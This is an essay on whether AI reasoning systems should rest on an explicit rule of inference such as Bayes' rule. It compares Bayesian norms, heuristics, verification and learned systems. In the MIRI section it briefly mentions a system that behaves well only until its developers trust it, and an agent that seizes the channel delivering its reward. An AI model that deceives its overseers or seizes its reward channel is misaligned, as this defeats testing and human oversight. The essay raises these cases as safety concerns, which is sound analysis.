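# Should AI reasoning systems be grounded in an explicit principle of inference?

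## What it means to ground a reasoning system in a principle of inference

Inference is the step from evidence or existing beliefs to a further conclusion. A person who learns that it rained last night and concludes that the ground is wet makes an inference, and so does a program that computes the probability of a disease from a blood test. Researchers in artificial intelligence disagree about whether machines that make inferences should be grounded in a normative principle of inference, which is a stated rule for what a reasoner ought to believe given its evidence. The usual candidate is Bayes' rule, an equation of probability theory named after Thomas Bayes, whose paper on the subject appeared in 1763. Some researchers want the rule as a check on machines whose workings nobody can follow. Others trust methods with a good record, or doubt that any single rule is enough. The two sides can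 easily misunderstand each other because a system can be "grounded" in a rule in at least three ways, and being grounded in one way does not guarantee being grounded in the others.

### Inference, norms and heuristics

The fields involved in this debate use the word "inference" differently. Philosophers tend to mean a kind of movement in thought. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) describes the standard case as moving from one belief to another, with the justification for the first typically carrying over to the second. In statistics, inference means generalising from a sample, and in machine learning it usually means prediction, as Højer (2025) points out in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*. Engineers also use the word for running a trained language model to produce text. This use can mislead, because the debate about principles concerns the conclusions a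 reasoner draws from evidence.

In a deductive inference, the conclusion must be true if the premises are, but most inferences are not deductive. The physicist Jaynes, in *Probability Theory*, imagines a policeman who hears a burglar alarm at night and sees a masked man crawl out through the broken window of a jewellery shop with a bag full of jewels. The policeman decides at once that the man is dishonest. He could be wrong, since the man might be the shop's owner, who came home from a masquerade without his key and is rescuing his stock after a passing truck threw a stone through the glass. The evidence makes dishonesty very plausible without making it certain, and it would count for much less if policemen ran into innocent men in this position every night. A rule for plausible inference has to measure how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, which deductive logic cannot do.

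A faulty inference is still an inference. In an example from Gottlieb and colleagues, a mathematics teacher who marks a faulty step does not conclude that the pupil failed to infer anything. Describing what a reasoner does therefore leaves open whether the reasoner did it well, and psychologists who study judgment keep the two questions separate. In *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, Baron (2012) defines a normative model as a standard for evaluating judgments, justified by philosophical and mathematical argument rather than by observing people. A descriptive model is a theory of how people actually arrive at their judgments. Baron separates the two because anyone who assumes that people are rational and derives the norms from their behaviour will conclude that people are rational and see nothing to improve. According to *Norms and Descriptions*, an article on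 theories of expected utility, the same theory can serve as a norm or as a description, depending on how someone uses it.

A heuristic is a procedure that people use because it tends to work, without having derived it from a general rule of correct inference. A mechanic who checks the battery first when a car won't start is using one. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) reports that psychologists often regard heuristics as approximations to a rational ideal. Baron notes that a person who relies on a heuristic can still do quite well when researchers evaluate the judgment against a normative model.

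### Bayes' rule and the alarm

Suppose that 1% of the machines in a factory have a fault. Every machine has an alarm, which goes off on 90% of the faulty machines and 9% of the others. If the alarm on one machine goes off, how probable is it that the machine is faulty?

Write H for the hypothesis that the machine is faulty and E for the evidence, the alarm. Bayes' rule is

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

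where the bar means "given". P(H) is the prior, the probability of a fault before anyone hears the alarm, here 0.01. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of an alarm if the machine is faulty, here 0.90. The denominator is the overall probability of an alarm, and it has two parts: faulty machines contribute 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009 and sound machines contribute 0.09 × 0.99 = 0.0891, which makes 0.0981. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior: 0.009 / 0.0981, or about 9.2%. The alarm is right about most machines, yet after it sounds the machine is still probably fine, because sound machines are so common that their false alarms outnumber the true ones by almost ten to one.

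The equation only relates probabilities that a reasoner holds at one time. The norm adds that a reasoner who learns E, and nothing else, ought to adopt the old P(H | E) as the new probability of H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this as a procedure for updating credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 to 1. The reasoner sets to 0 its credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1.

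| Possibility | Before | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, alarm sounds | 0.90% | 9.2% | 0 |
| Faulty, alarm silent | 0.10% | 0 | 0.11% |
| Sound, alarm sounds | 8.91% | 90.8% | 0 |
| Sound, alarm silent | 90.09% | 0 | 99.89% |

Before the evidence came in, a sound machine with a ringing alarm was 9.9 times as probable as a faulty one with a ringing alarm. That ratio stays the same afterwards, because the evidence fits both possibilities and so gives no reason to change it.

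The posterior after one piece of evidence serves as the prior for the next. If a second alarm of the same kind sounds, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the same calculation starts from 9.2% and ends at about 50%. Before knowing whether the second alarm will sound, a reasoner can also calculate the probability that it will. This is the posterior predictive, the probability of the next observation averaged over the hypotheses, weighted by their posteriors. Here it is 0.092 × 0.90 + 0.908 × 0.09, or about 16%, up from just under 10% before the first alarm.

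People find this hard. Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, gave 160 gynaecologists a problem with these same numbers, with breast cancer in place of the fault and a mammogram in place of the alarm. Sixty per cent of them believed that a woman who tests positive has an 80% to 90% chance of cancer, and 19% believed that the chance is 1%. The high answers are close to the detection rate of 90%, while the low ones repeat the prior and ignore the test result. Both are wrong according to the norm, though explaining why doctors give them requires a descriptive theory.

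Gigerenzer then had the doctors count. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 89 also test positive. So 9 of the 98 women who test positive have cancer, which is again 9.2%. Someone who counts this way gets the Bayesian answer without multiplying a prior by a likelihood. After one session, 87% of the doctors had mastered the method. In an earlier study, *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, physicians gave the correct posterior in 10% of cases when they saw probabilities and in 46% when they saw counts.

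### Coherence, calibration and KL divergence

Probabilities can go wrong in several ways, each with its own measure. Coherence is agreement with the axioms of probability. In Baron's example, someone who gives X a 0.6 chance of winning a competition and Y a 0.7 chance is incoherent, because only one of them can win and the two probabilities add up to more than one. A credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation is incoherent for the same reason, and a bookmaker could offer someone who bets on those credences a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But coherence is easy to achieve and doesn't guarantee accuracy. A monitor that reports, after every alarm, a 50% chance that the machine is faulty and a 50% chance that it is sound is coherent but far from the truth.

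Calibration compares stated probabilities with frequencies. About 80% of the claims to which a forecaster gives 80% should turn out true. The answer of 9.2% is calibrated, since about 92 of every 1,000 machines with a ringing alarm are faulty. A monitor that ignores the alarm and reports 1% for every machine is also calibrated, because 1% of all machines are faulty. That monitor is coherent too, but it doesn't help a mechanic decide which machine to open.

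To catch that failure an experimenter needs the right answer for each case. A reference posterior is one that the experimenter works out, exactly or numerically, in order to compare a system's answers with it. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a reference distribution p and a system's distribution q is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

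in bits. Take p to be the posterior after an alarm, 9.2% faulty and 90.8% sound. A system that answers 10% is 0.0006 bits away. One that answers 1% is 0.18 bits away, and one that answers 90%, like many of the gynaecologists, is 2.6 bits away. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is infinite if the system gives no probability at all to something that can happen. It is also lopsided: with p and q exchanged, the 0.18 bits for the answer of 1% become 0.09, so a careful report of a KL divergence includes its direction.

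All these figures depend on the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses considered. Suppose an engineer does not know how often the alarm goes off for machines with no fault, and she considers only two rates, 5% and 9%, when the real rate is 20%. Her model is misspecified, meaning that none of her hypotheses is true. If she updates by Bayes' rule on a long record of machines with no fault, she will become nearly certain of 9%, the closer of the two, and more data will never lead her to 20%.

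### Three meanings of "grounded"

The claim that a reasoning system rests on Bayes' rule may mean that the rule is the standard for judging the system's outputs. This is the weakest reading, and it implies nothing about how the system works internally. Baron observes that most normative models in his field likewise define a good answer without specifying the steps that lead to it. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* describes the same usage in artificial intelligence, where calling a program rational means comparing its behaviour with a benchmark.

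A stronger claim is that the rule is the training target. Imagine that engineers show a neural network the records of 100,000 past machines, each with its alarm reading and the verdict of a later inspection. For every machine the network puts out a probability q of a fault, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the inspectors found. Over the machines with a ringing alarm the average penalty is

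$$-\left[\,0.092 \log q + 0.908 \log (1-q)\,\right]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = 0.092, the posterior. The penalty, called the cross-entropy, exceeds its minimum by exactly the KL divergence between the posterior and the network's answer, so training that lowers the cross-entropy also lowers the divergence. The engineers never gave the network the prior or the likelihoods, and their code never divides 0.009 by 0.0981. This does not show that training reaches the posterior.

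The strongest claim is that the program executes the rule itself. Such a program stores the numbers 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09, and multiplies, adds and divides them as in the worked example. Jaynes imagines a machine of this sort, a robot whose brain the reader is to design "so that it reasons according to certain definite rules".

A program can meet the standard without following the procedure. A two-line program could print 9.2% if the alarm sounds and 0.11% if it is silent. In this factory, its answers match those of the program that computes the posterior, to the precision printed, so it meets the standard even though it contains no rule of inference. The difference matters when conditions change. If a bad batch of parts raises the share of faulty machines to 10%, the correct posterior after an alarm becomes 0.09 / 0.171, or 53%. An engineer can get that answer from the program that computes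 the posterior by changing one stored number, but the two-line program will keep printing 9.2% until someone works out the new figure and enters it.

The procedure also doesn't guarantee good answers. If the program that executes the rule has a prior of 50% instead of 1%, it will compute a 91% probability of a fault after an alarm, when only 9% of the machines that set off an alarm are faulty. Its probabilities are coherent and it updates them correctly, so it fails only on a standard that also covers the prior. A trained network can fail to meet the standard when conditions change. A network that learned its task in the factory with the bad batch will output 53% after an alarm, and will continue to do so if its owners move it to a factory where 1% of the machines are faulty.

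Cognitive scientists describe the same gap in people. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) distinguish the problem a mind solves, and its ideal solution, from the process the mind uses to approximate that solution. Bayes' rule can describe either one. They write that quite different machinery may approximate the ideal very well, so behaviour that fits the rule does not establish that something like the rule is at work inside. Gottlieb and colleagues cite the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum for the converse view that a mind can have a rule built into it and still rarely conform to it, because of frequent errors in carrying it out.

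These distinctions matter most for large language models, the systems behind current chatbots. Such a model is a neural network, which consists of simple units connected by numerical weights. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Its developers design the network's layout and write the algorithm that adjusts the weights, often over trillions of tokens, to make the actual next token more probable. No person writes the weights themselves, and whatever takes the finished model from evidence to a conclusion is spread across them, so nobody can find its rule of inference by reading the code.

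In the basic stage of training, language models are also trained to minimise cross-entropy, but they predict text. If the only text about mammograms were the replies of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists, the model with the lowest penalty would give 60% of its probability to answers between 80% and 90%. Højer adds that nothing in this objective forces a model to treat two logically equivalent texts alike. Once somebody has entered the numbers, a program that executes Bayes' rule gives the same answer whether the alarm problem was stated in percentages or in counts. For a language model, as for the physicians, only a test can establish whether the wording changes the answer.

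## Why some want a principle and others trust heuristics

Wording can change a language model's answer a great deal. Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, started from a well-known puzzle that describes a woman called Linda as outspoken and concerned with social justice, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Most people choose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The model that Mukherjee and Chang tested avoided this mistake in all 100 trials, even after they changed Linda's name. They then wrote new puzzles with the same structure. The model read a short paragraph about some interest and had to say whether its writer was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have both that occupation and the interest. It chose the combination in 73% of trials, and in 96% when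 they rephrased the question to ask who the author was.

People who want a principle of inference can draw two arguments from this experiment. First, the 96% count as errors only under the rule that a combination is never more probable than any of its parts. Second, the model's perfect score on the familiar puzzle did not predict how it would handle the new ones.

### Errors and the standard that reveals them

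*Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018), by Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI risk, generalizes the argument about errors. A toolbox-thinker keeps many methods, picks one to suit the occasion, and distrusts anyone who talks of a single best way. A law-thinker holds that some facts about what is best are true whether or not anyone can act on them. Yudkowsky illustrates both views with a maze. If walls connect the entrance to the exit, a walker who keeps one hand on the left wall will get out, though probably not by the shortest path. Taking a single right turn because the owner says it lies on the shortest path would be a mistake, since the walker might then end up circling an island of walls. Still, the shortest path exists, and its length doesn't depend on how anyone walks. Comparing it with the length of the walker's path shows how much shorter the walk could be with a better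 method, such as a mapping app.

Yudkowsky claims that Bayesian updating is the equivalent of the shortest path for inference, because no other update has a higher expected score. In the factory alarm example, answering 9.2% minimizes the average penalty. But that expected score is calculated from the reasoner's own probabilities. An engineer whose hypotheses leave out the real false-alarm rate can update perfectly and still predict worse than a colleague who guesses that rate for no good reason. The argument therefore depends on both the premise that an error is a departure from some standard and the premise that the reasoner's model is good enough for the Bayesian answer to be the right standard.

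A programmer who commented on Ngo's *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), an essay critical of Yudkowsky's view, describes how Bayes' rule helped find a mistake in a large company's spelling checker. After years of changes, the program still combined a prior with evidence, but it raised two of the probabilities to different powers, which earlier engineers had fitted to data. Bayes' rule made the unequal powers look suspicious, and the programmer could think of no reason for them to differ. Part of the test data turned out to be in the training data too, so the unequal powers had only seemed to help. When the team corrected the evaluation and made the powers equal, the program improved. This is one person's unverified story, and even the repaired formula was not exactly Bayes' rule, because the shared power was not 1.

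This argument supports using an explicit principle as a standard for judging a system, but it gives no reason to make the system execute that principle.

A standard also has to fit the question. In *Bounded Rationality* (1997), Gigerenzer complains that psychologists reduce sound reasoning to a simple rule, such as Bayes' rule or the conjunction rule, without looking at the content of the task. Someone who hears both options about Linda might reasonably take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, and then "feminist bank teller" can be more probable. A similar reading is possible in some of Mukherjee and Chang's puzzles. The model changed its answer when they reminded it that anyone who fits the narrower option also fits the broader one, but a chatbot may change an answer just because a user questions it.

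### Why good test results may not be enough

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced AI, built a research programme on the argument about testing. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, start from the premise that a capable system will meet situations its programmers never imagined. They add that powerful search processes find solutions nobody expected, and that a mistake by a machine smarter than people could be catastrophic. If so, extensive testing and a feeling that the system will keep working are not enough, and someone has to understand why it should behave well in situations where no one has tested it.

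Their example is a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution used the circuit board's tracks as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, so it would have failed without that computer. Soares argues in *MIRI's Approach* (2015) that testing on a simulated board would not have exposed the danger, because the designers would have left radio reception out of the simulation. Mukherjee and Chang found a similar problem in a language model. When they asked whether a text came from an AI or from GPT-4 in particular, the model chose the narrower answer in 54% of trials. It never did so when the named model was GPT-2 or GPT-5 (which did not yet exist). A developer who tested only those two names would have missed the problem.

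Soares and Fallenstein think that understanding a system requires knowing both exactly what problem it should solve and why this particular system solves it. They illustrate the first part with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because each step of a calculation follows from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described the idea Poe was missing, that a program can treat the game as a tree of possible positions and work backwards from the final ones to find the best move. No computer can search the whole tree, but a programmer who understands it knows that a rule of thumb such as counting the pieces is supposed to estimate the result with best play, and can ask when the estimate will be wrong.

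Probability theory already gives some help of this kind. If a program's prior for a hypothesis is 0, Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by 0, so the posterior is also 0 however strongly the evidence favours the hypothesis. A programmer who checks for zero priors can therefore tell in advance which hypotheses the program will never come to believe. Soares gives this as one reason engineers need the theory even if they never build a perfect Bayesian reasoner. However, MIRI did not believe the existing theory was sufficient. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists a supporting paper on reasoning under logical uncertainty, which concerns reasoners who know the relevant facts but have not worked out everything that follows from them.

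Jacob Cannell, in the comments under Soares's essay, objected that machine learning has become more like computer graphics. Graphics engineers combine many special-purpose approximations and choose among them by experiment, because the trade-offs are too complicated to analyse. He suggested developing safe AI the same way, starting with a population of childlike systems and keeping the safest designs as they grow more intelligent. Soares replied that the builders of expert systems, programs that reasoned from handwritten rules, could have defended their methods in the same words before Judea Pearl and others formalised probabilistic models and replaced a whole class of ad hoc solutions. Cannell answered that this happened in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that most of the ad hoc methods that were replaced gave way to neural networks.

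Another commenter raised the possibility of a system that behaves well only until its developers trust it. Cannell's plan has a serious gap because selecting the designs that pass the tests would not remove such a system. MIRI's programme also has a gap, because a theory of ideal reasoning cannot expose a deceptive system until somebody connects the theory to how the system works. Soares and Fallenstein expected that part of the task to wait for practical systems. Language models became capable before the theory was ready, and the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* marked the institute's turn towards policy and outreach. This is a reason to doubt that theory will arrive in time, but it gives little reason to think that tests are enough without it.

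If the argument about testing is right, a standard for outputs is not enough. Confidence in untested cases requires a connection between how the system works and the correct answers. A program that executes Bayes' rule has that connection, at least for the inferences its model covers. Training a network to approximate the posterior gives evidence about the kinds of cases in the training data, but the dispute is over whether the network will do as well on other kinds.

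### Russell's well-founded AI

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, recalls in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the early field equated intelligence with rationality, so a machine counted as more intelligent the more likely its actions were to achieve its goals. Russell now wants a standard that covers more than behaviour. In *Community Perspective*, an interview published by Schmidt Sciences, the foundation that funds his work, he calls an AI system "well-founded" if people can understand rigorously how it works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do.

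Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Russell* describes Russell's plan to combine probabilistic programming with formal verification and a theory of agents built from separate components. In probabilistic programming, an engineer writes a model of how the data come about, and the software works out what the evidence implies. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification.

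Such a proof needs an exact statement of what the program should do. For the alarm monitor, the specification might require the correct posterior, to the nearest tenth of a per cent, for every prior from 0 to 1. An engineer could prove that the program that multiplies and divides meets this specification, even for untested priors. The two-line program that only prints stored answers fails it. If the specification required only that the monitor be sensible, there would be nothing to prove about either program. The argument mainly supports systems that execute the rule, because their steps can be proved correct in this way. It would extend to a trained network only if someone could prove a comparable statement about its weights.

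Russell says his approach could give people "absolute confidence" that AI will act in their interests. A proof about inference cannot provide that, because its guarantee is only as good as the specification behind it. A monitor with the wrong false-alarm rate can satisfy the specification above and mislead every mechanic in the factory. Soares and Fallenstein describe a worse case, involving a measure of intelligence defined by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that scores an agent by the reward it receives through its observations. The measure is precise, but an agent could score extremely well by seizing control of the channel that delivers the reward.

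### Choosing a policy for the domain

Some critics of a single rule accept probability theory. In *Inference Policies*, a workshop paper from about 1989, Lehner (2013) agrees that rational beliefs should obey the probability axioms, but denies that a useful program must therefore be Bayesian. He argues that a program's designers should choose an inference policy, a procedure for a whole class of problems, based on what its users need.

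In one of Lehner's examples, a program that advises a human decision-maker receives the opinions of two experts. Both are calibrated, and the first usually gives more extreme probabilities, but nobody knows how far their opinions overlap. If the prior is 50% and both experts say 80%, the answer should be about 94% if their opinions are independent, but only 80% if the second expert just repeats the first. Lehner suggests that the program might ignore the second expert. This wastes information, but it keeps the advice calibrated, so the user knows how far to trust it. A Bayesian could instead place a prior on the overlap, though a bad prior would make the advice miscalibrated.

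In another example of the trade-off, a system knows that statement A has probability 0.8 and statement B has probability 0.6, but not how they are related. Other programs may ask it about any combination of the two, and the probability of "A and B" could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Lehner wants the answers to be calibrated across all the statements they might ask about. The system can achieve this exactly by ignoring the 0.8 and 0.6. A and B allow four possible states, and the system gives each one 25%. Exactly one of the four is true, so a quarter of the statements given 25% are true whatever the facts. Similarly, it gives A, B and their negations 50% each, and half of them are true.

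| Belief in A | Belief in B | Expected squared error | Calibration over all statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.40 | not guaranteed |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.41 | guaranteed on average |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.49 | guaranteed on average |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | exact |

The error is the sum of a term for A and a term for B. In the top row, the term for A is 0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16, and the term for B is 0.24. Exact calibration raises the total by a quarter because it discards all the system's information. Few users would want that, although many might accept the second row, which adds only 0.01 to the error.

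Lehner also defends logics that jump to conclusions and retract them later. They are poor general theories of inference and can lead to very improbable beliefs. But they may suit an environment where someone has designed the cues to be helpful, false conclusions soon become apparent, and there is time to backtrack. An airport is such an environment for a traveller following the signs.

These examples count against making every program execute Bayes' rule, and they show that a user could want to judge a program's outputs by standards other than the posterior. But Lehner compares the policies by their expected errors and expected frequencies, so the designer is still reasoning with probabilities. He says that Bayesian reasoning about a domain can lead a designer to choose a non-Bayesian procedure within it. A Bayesian can agree, because Bayesians treat the choice of a procedure like any other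 decision.

### Take-the-best against regression

Psychologists have studied the fit between methods and environments in more detail. In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed that people satisfice, meaning they look for a good-enough option instead of the best one. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) give the example of a buyer who views houses one after another, decides what would be acceptable, and takes the first house that meets that standard. Simon held that people use such rules because of the tasks they face as well as the limits of their minds.

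Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested a rule called take-the-best by having a program choose the larger of two German cities. If the program recognised only one city, it chose that one. Otherwise it went through a list of cues, such as whether a city is a state capital or has a university, and chose the city favoured by the first cue on which the two differed. The cues were ordered by validity, which is how often a cue points to the larger city among the pairs in which it differs. The program ignored all later cues, however many of them favoured the other city. In the simulations, take-the-best was faster than its competitors and at least as accurate. One competitor was multiple regression, which gives each cue a weight and adds them up.

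*Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart*, in Behavioral Scientist, recounts a later contest by Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein that covered 20 environments, including school dropout rates and the fertility of fish. The methods learned from part of the data and predicted the rest. Take-the-best was right in 71% of cases, compared with 69% for a rule that gives all cues equal weight and 68% for multiple regression.

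How can a method win by ignoring information? For numerical predictions, statisticians divide the expected error into three parts:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is the error a method makes on average over many samples, and variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. A method with many adjustable weights can have low bias, but in a small sample it also fits chance patterns that will not recur. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) give the example of a company that classes customers as inactive once they have bought nothing for nine months. The rule is crude, so its bias is probably high. But it has only one number to estimate, so an unusual sample can't distort its predictions much.

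Collins, in *The power of heuristics*, quotes the researchers' own warning that only some heuristics will do well in any given environment. The study of which heuristics suit which environments is called ecological rationality. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, mention several conditions that favour heuristics, one of which is easy to check by hand. Suppose four yes-or-no cues have correct weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The last three add up to 7, so they can never outweigh the first, and the last two can never outweigh the second. Take-the-best, using the cues in that order, will therefore make the same choice as the full weighted sum for every pair of options.

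The contest shows that using all the information is not always the best procedure. It is weaker evidence against Bayes' rule, because the lead of three percentage points was over ordinary regression, which uses no prior knowledge about the weights. The researchers also scored every method by its proportion of correct answers, a standard that does not depend on Bayes' rule.

### Are heuristics Bayesian after all?

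Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, accept that the heuristics do well and give a Bayesian explanation. Take the rule that gives every cue the same weight. Suppose a reasoner knows the direction of each cue, so that no weight is negative, and expects the weights to be small. A prior for this is half of a bell curve with width η, which makes the posterior

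$$p(w \mid D) \;\propto\; p(D \mid w)\,\prod_j e^{-w_j^2/2\eta^2}, \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

where w stands for the weights and D for the data. If η is very large, the prior hardly matters, and the result is close to ordinary regression. As η shrinks towards zero, the prior allows only tiny weights. The data cannot tell one set of tiny weights from another, so the posterior mean of every weight approaches the same value, η√(2/π). With equal weights, the reasoner picks whichever city has more cues in its favour, and that is the heuristic. The three researchers derive take-the-best from a different prior, which discourages the regression from using the correlations between cues. In the limit it assesses each cue separately, and a decision that relies on the strongest one gives take-the-best.

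This might support the principle less than it appears to. In the limit, the posterior for the weights is the prior, so the reasoner has stopped learning from the data how much each cue matters. And if theorists may search for a prior after seeing which method won, they will be able to call a great many successful methods "Bayesian" without explaining why they succeed.

Parpart and colleagues avoid this to some extent, because their analysis has a testable consequence. If ignoring information were an advantage in itself, the extreme priors should have performed best. But in all their simulations, a prior of intermediate strength did better than either the heuristic or ordinary regression. The Bayesian account therefore led to methods that beat the heuristic, which its defenders had not found by focusing on its simplicity. This supports Bayes' rule as a standard and as a guide for designing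 methods. It doesn't show that take-the-best carries out Bayes' rule, since nobody who uses it computes a posterior.

The rule also did not determine how strong the prior should be. The best strength depended on the environment, and Parpart and colleagues compared many strengths to see which predicted well. When Gigerenzer says a heuristic fits its environment, and Parpart and colleagues say its implied prior is close to the truth, they are describing much the same dependence. Neither description helps a designer who knows nothing about the environment.

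### Does an unreachable ideal teach anything?

Ngo objects to the philosophical view that an ideal Bayesian reasoner should shape how researchers think about real ones, though not to Bayesian statistics. He compares the ideal reasoner to Blockhead, a machine from a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block that consists of one gigantic lookup table. In Ngo's version, the table contains the best action for every possible series of inputs over the next million years. The machine would behave perfectly, but nobody would study it to learn how thinking works, because it doesn't think. Ngo argues that an ideal Bayesian is likewise too different from a real reasoner to guide research on one. It would have to consider every possible universe and work out how each one develops, and no limited reasoner does anything similar.

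In a dialogue in the essay, Alice tries to follow the Bayesian ideal literally. Ideal Bayesians have already accounted for their old evidence, so she reasons that rethinking old evidence should not change her mind. They consider every hypothesis, so she should spend time on hypotheses about evil demons. They gain nothing from making predictions in advance, so she need not make any. Each time, Bob, who recommended Bayesianism to her, tells her to use common sense. Ngo concludes that people choose by intuition which features of the ideal to copy, and that the mathematics then makes those intuitions seem more authoritative than they are. He mentions a writer who calculated that the probability of human extinction from AI was below 1 in 10²⁰⁰.

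Yudkowsky answers with a comparison to the Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine that no real engine can surpass. Engineers can't build one, but the theory can help them look for waste, such as heat escaping from the combustion chamber. A commenter under Ngo's essay makes the same comparison and adds that writing equations on a car's engine won't make it more efficient. The comparison works well when someone can measure how far a system is from the ideal. Engineers can measure an engine's efficiency, and an experimenter with a reference posterior can measure how far answers to the alarm problem are from it. There is no such reference for the probability of human extinction, so Ngo's complaint about false authority is much harder to answer there.

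Ngo keeps more of the principle than his title suggests. He agrees that a probability should depend on prior beliefs and evidence, and that it should be judged by a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects her best score when she reports her real probability, as with the logarithmic penalty in the factory example. Ngo largely accepts this standard for outputs but denies that the ideal describes how a good reasoner works, so he criticizes people who try to build or understand a mind as a rough copy of it.

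### Systems that learned without a stated rule

A different argument for doing without a principle comes from machine learning. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that take advantage of increasing computation had repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He wrote that two such methods, search and learning, seem to scale without limit. His examples include chess, Go, computer vision and speech recognition, where statistical methods outperformed programs built on expert knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

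Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" offers mixed evidence on whether to give a machine a principle of inference, though people sometimes cite it against any attempt to do so. The hidden Markov models that won in speech recognition were explicit probability models, and they beat handmade rules that many people would call heuristics. Sutton's history is evidence against building experts' knowledge of a subject into a system, but it doesn't settle whether a general rule of inference would succeed with enough computation.

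Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, conclude from recent language models that many reasoning tasks do not require manipulating symbols by rules, contrary to what philosophers and some computer scientists had believed. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers first train them to imitate detailed solutions written by people, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward may come from human ratings or from a program that checks the answer. Kempt and Lavie also call the resulting reasoning brittle, and trace this to a lack of common sense and of contact with the world.

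The success of these models is strong evidence that a system can become capable without executing a stated rule of inference. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that systems built from poorly understood heuristics might well become superintelligent, but they worried about whether anyone could then trust them. The models' success does little to answer that worry. Developers also still relied on standards. A program that checks answers to mathematical problems contains an exact rule for what counts as correct, even if the model does not. No such checker exists for most judgments about uncertain matters. A single inspection of the factory machine can't show whether 9.2% was the right probability of a fault, so developers who want to reward good probabilities have to decide what a good probability is.

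## The theorems that single out probability theory

A developer who rewards good probabilities assumes that a system's degrees of belief should be probabilities. That assumption needs an argument, because a reasoner could grade its beliefs in many other ways, such as adding up points for and against a claim. Probabilities run from 0 to 1, the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1, and the probability of "A and B" is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Mathematicians have derived these rules from requirements on consistent reasoning, from the need to avoid bets that are certain to lose money, and from the aim of having accurate beliefs.

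### Jaynes's robot

The physicist Richard Cox published the argument from consistent reasoning in 1946, and Jaynes later built *Probability Theory* around it. Jaynes asks his readers to design an imaginary robot that reasons only about propositions that are definitely true or false, whether or not anyone can find out which. The robot can consider "Beethoven and Berlioz never met", but not a claim about whose music has the better sustained quality. The notation (A | C) stands for the plausibility the robot assigns to A given that C is true, which at this stage need not be a probability.

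Jaynes then lists what he wants from the robot, calling these desiderata because they state goals and do not assert that anything is true. Plausibilities should be real numbers, with larger numbers for more plausible propositions, because a physical machine has to store them as something like a voltage. They should also agree qualitatively with common sense. For example, if new information makes A more plausible and leaves the plausibility of B given A unchanged, "A and B" must not become less plausible. Finally, the robot should be consistent, which for Jaynes means that it gets the same result however it works out a conclusion, ignores no relevant evidence, and assigns the same plausibilities whenever its state of knowledge is the same.

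Now suppose the robot wants the plausibility of "A and B". The separate plausibilities of A and B are not enough. Two coins tossed separately are both heads a quarter of the time, while a single coin has heads on top and tails underneath half the time, though each of these claims taken alone is as likely as not. The robot can instead judge B first, and then judge A on the supposition that B is true. So there should be some function F, continuous and increasing, with

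$$(AB \mid C) = F\big[(A \mid BC),\ (B \mid C)\big]$$

where AB means "A and B". A third proposition narrows down F. The robot can work out the plausibility of "A and B and D" by joining B and D first, or by joining A and B first. With x for the plausibility of A given the other two, y for B given D, and z for D alone, consistency requires

$$F\big(x, F(y,z)\big) = F\big(F(x,y), z\big)$$

Multiplication satisfies this equation. So does addition, but addition is only multiplication on a different scale, as anyone who has used logarithms knows. Cox's central result is that the same holds for every suitably smooth solution: there is a way of relabelling plausibilities, p, that turns F into multiplication. On the new scale,

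$$p(AB \mid C) = p(A \mid BC)\; p(B \mid C)$$

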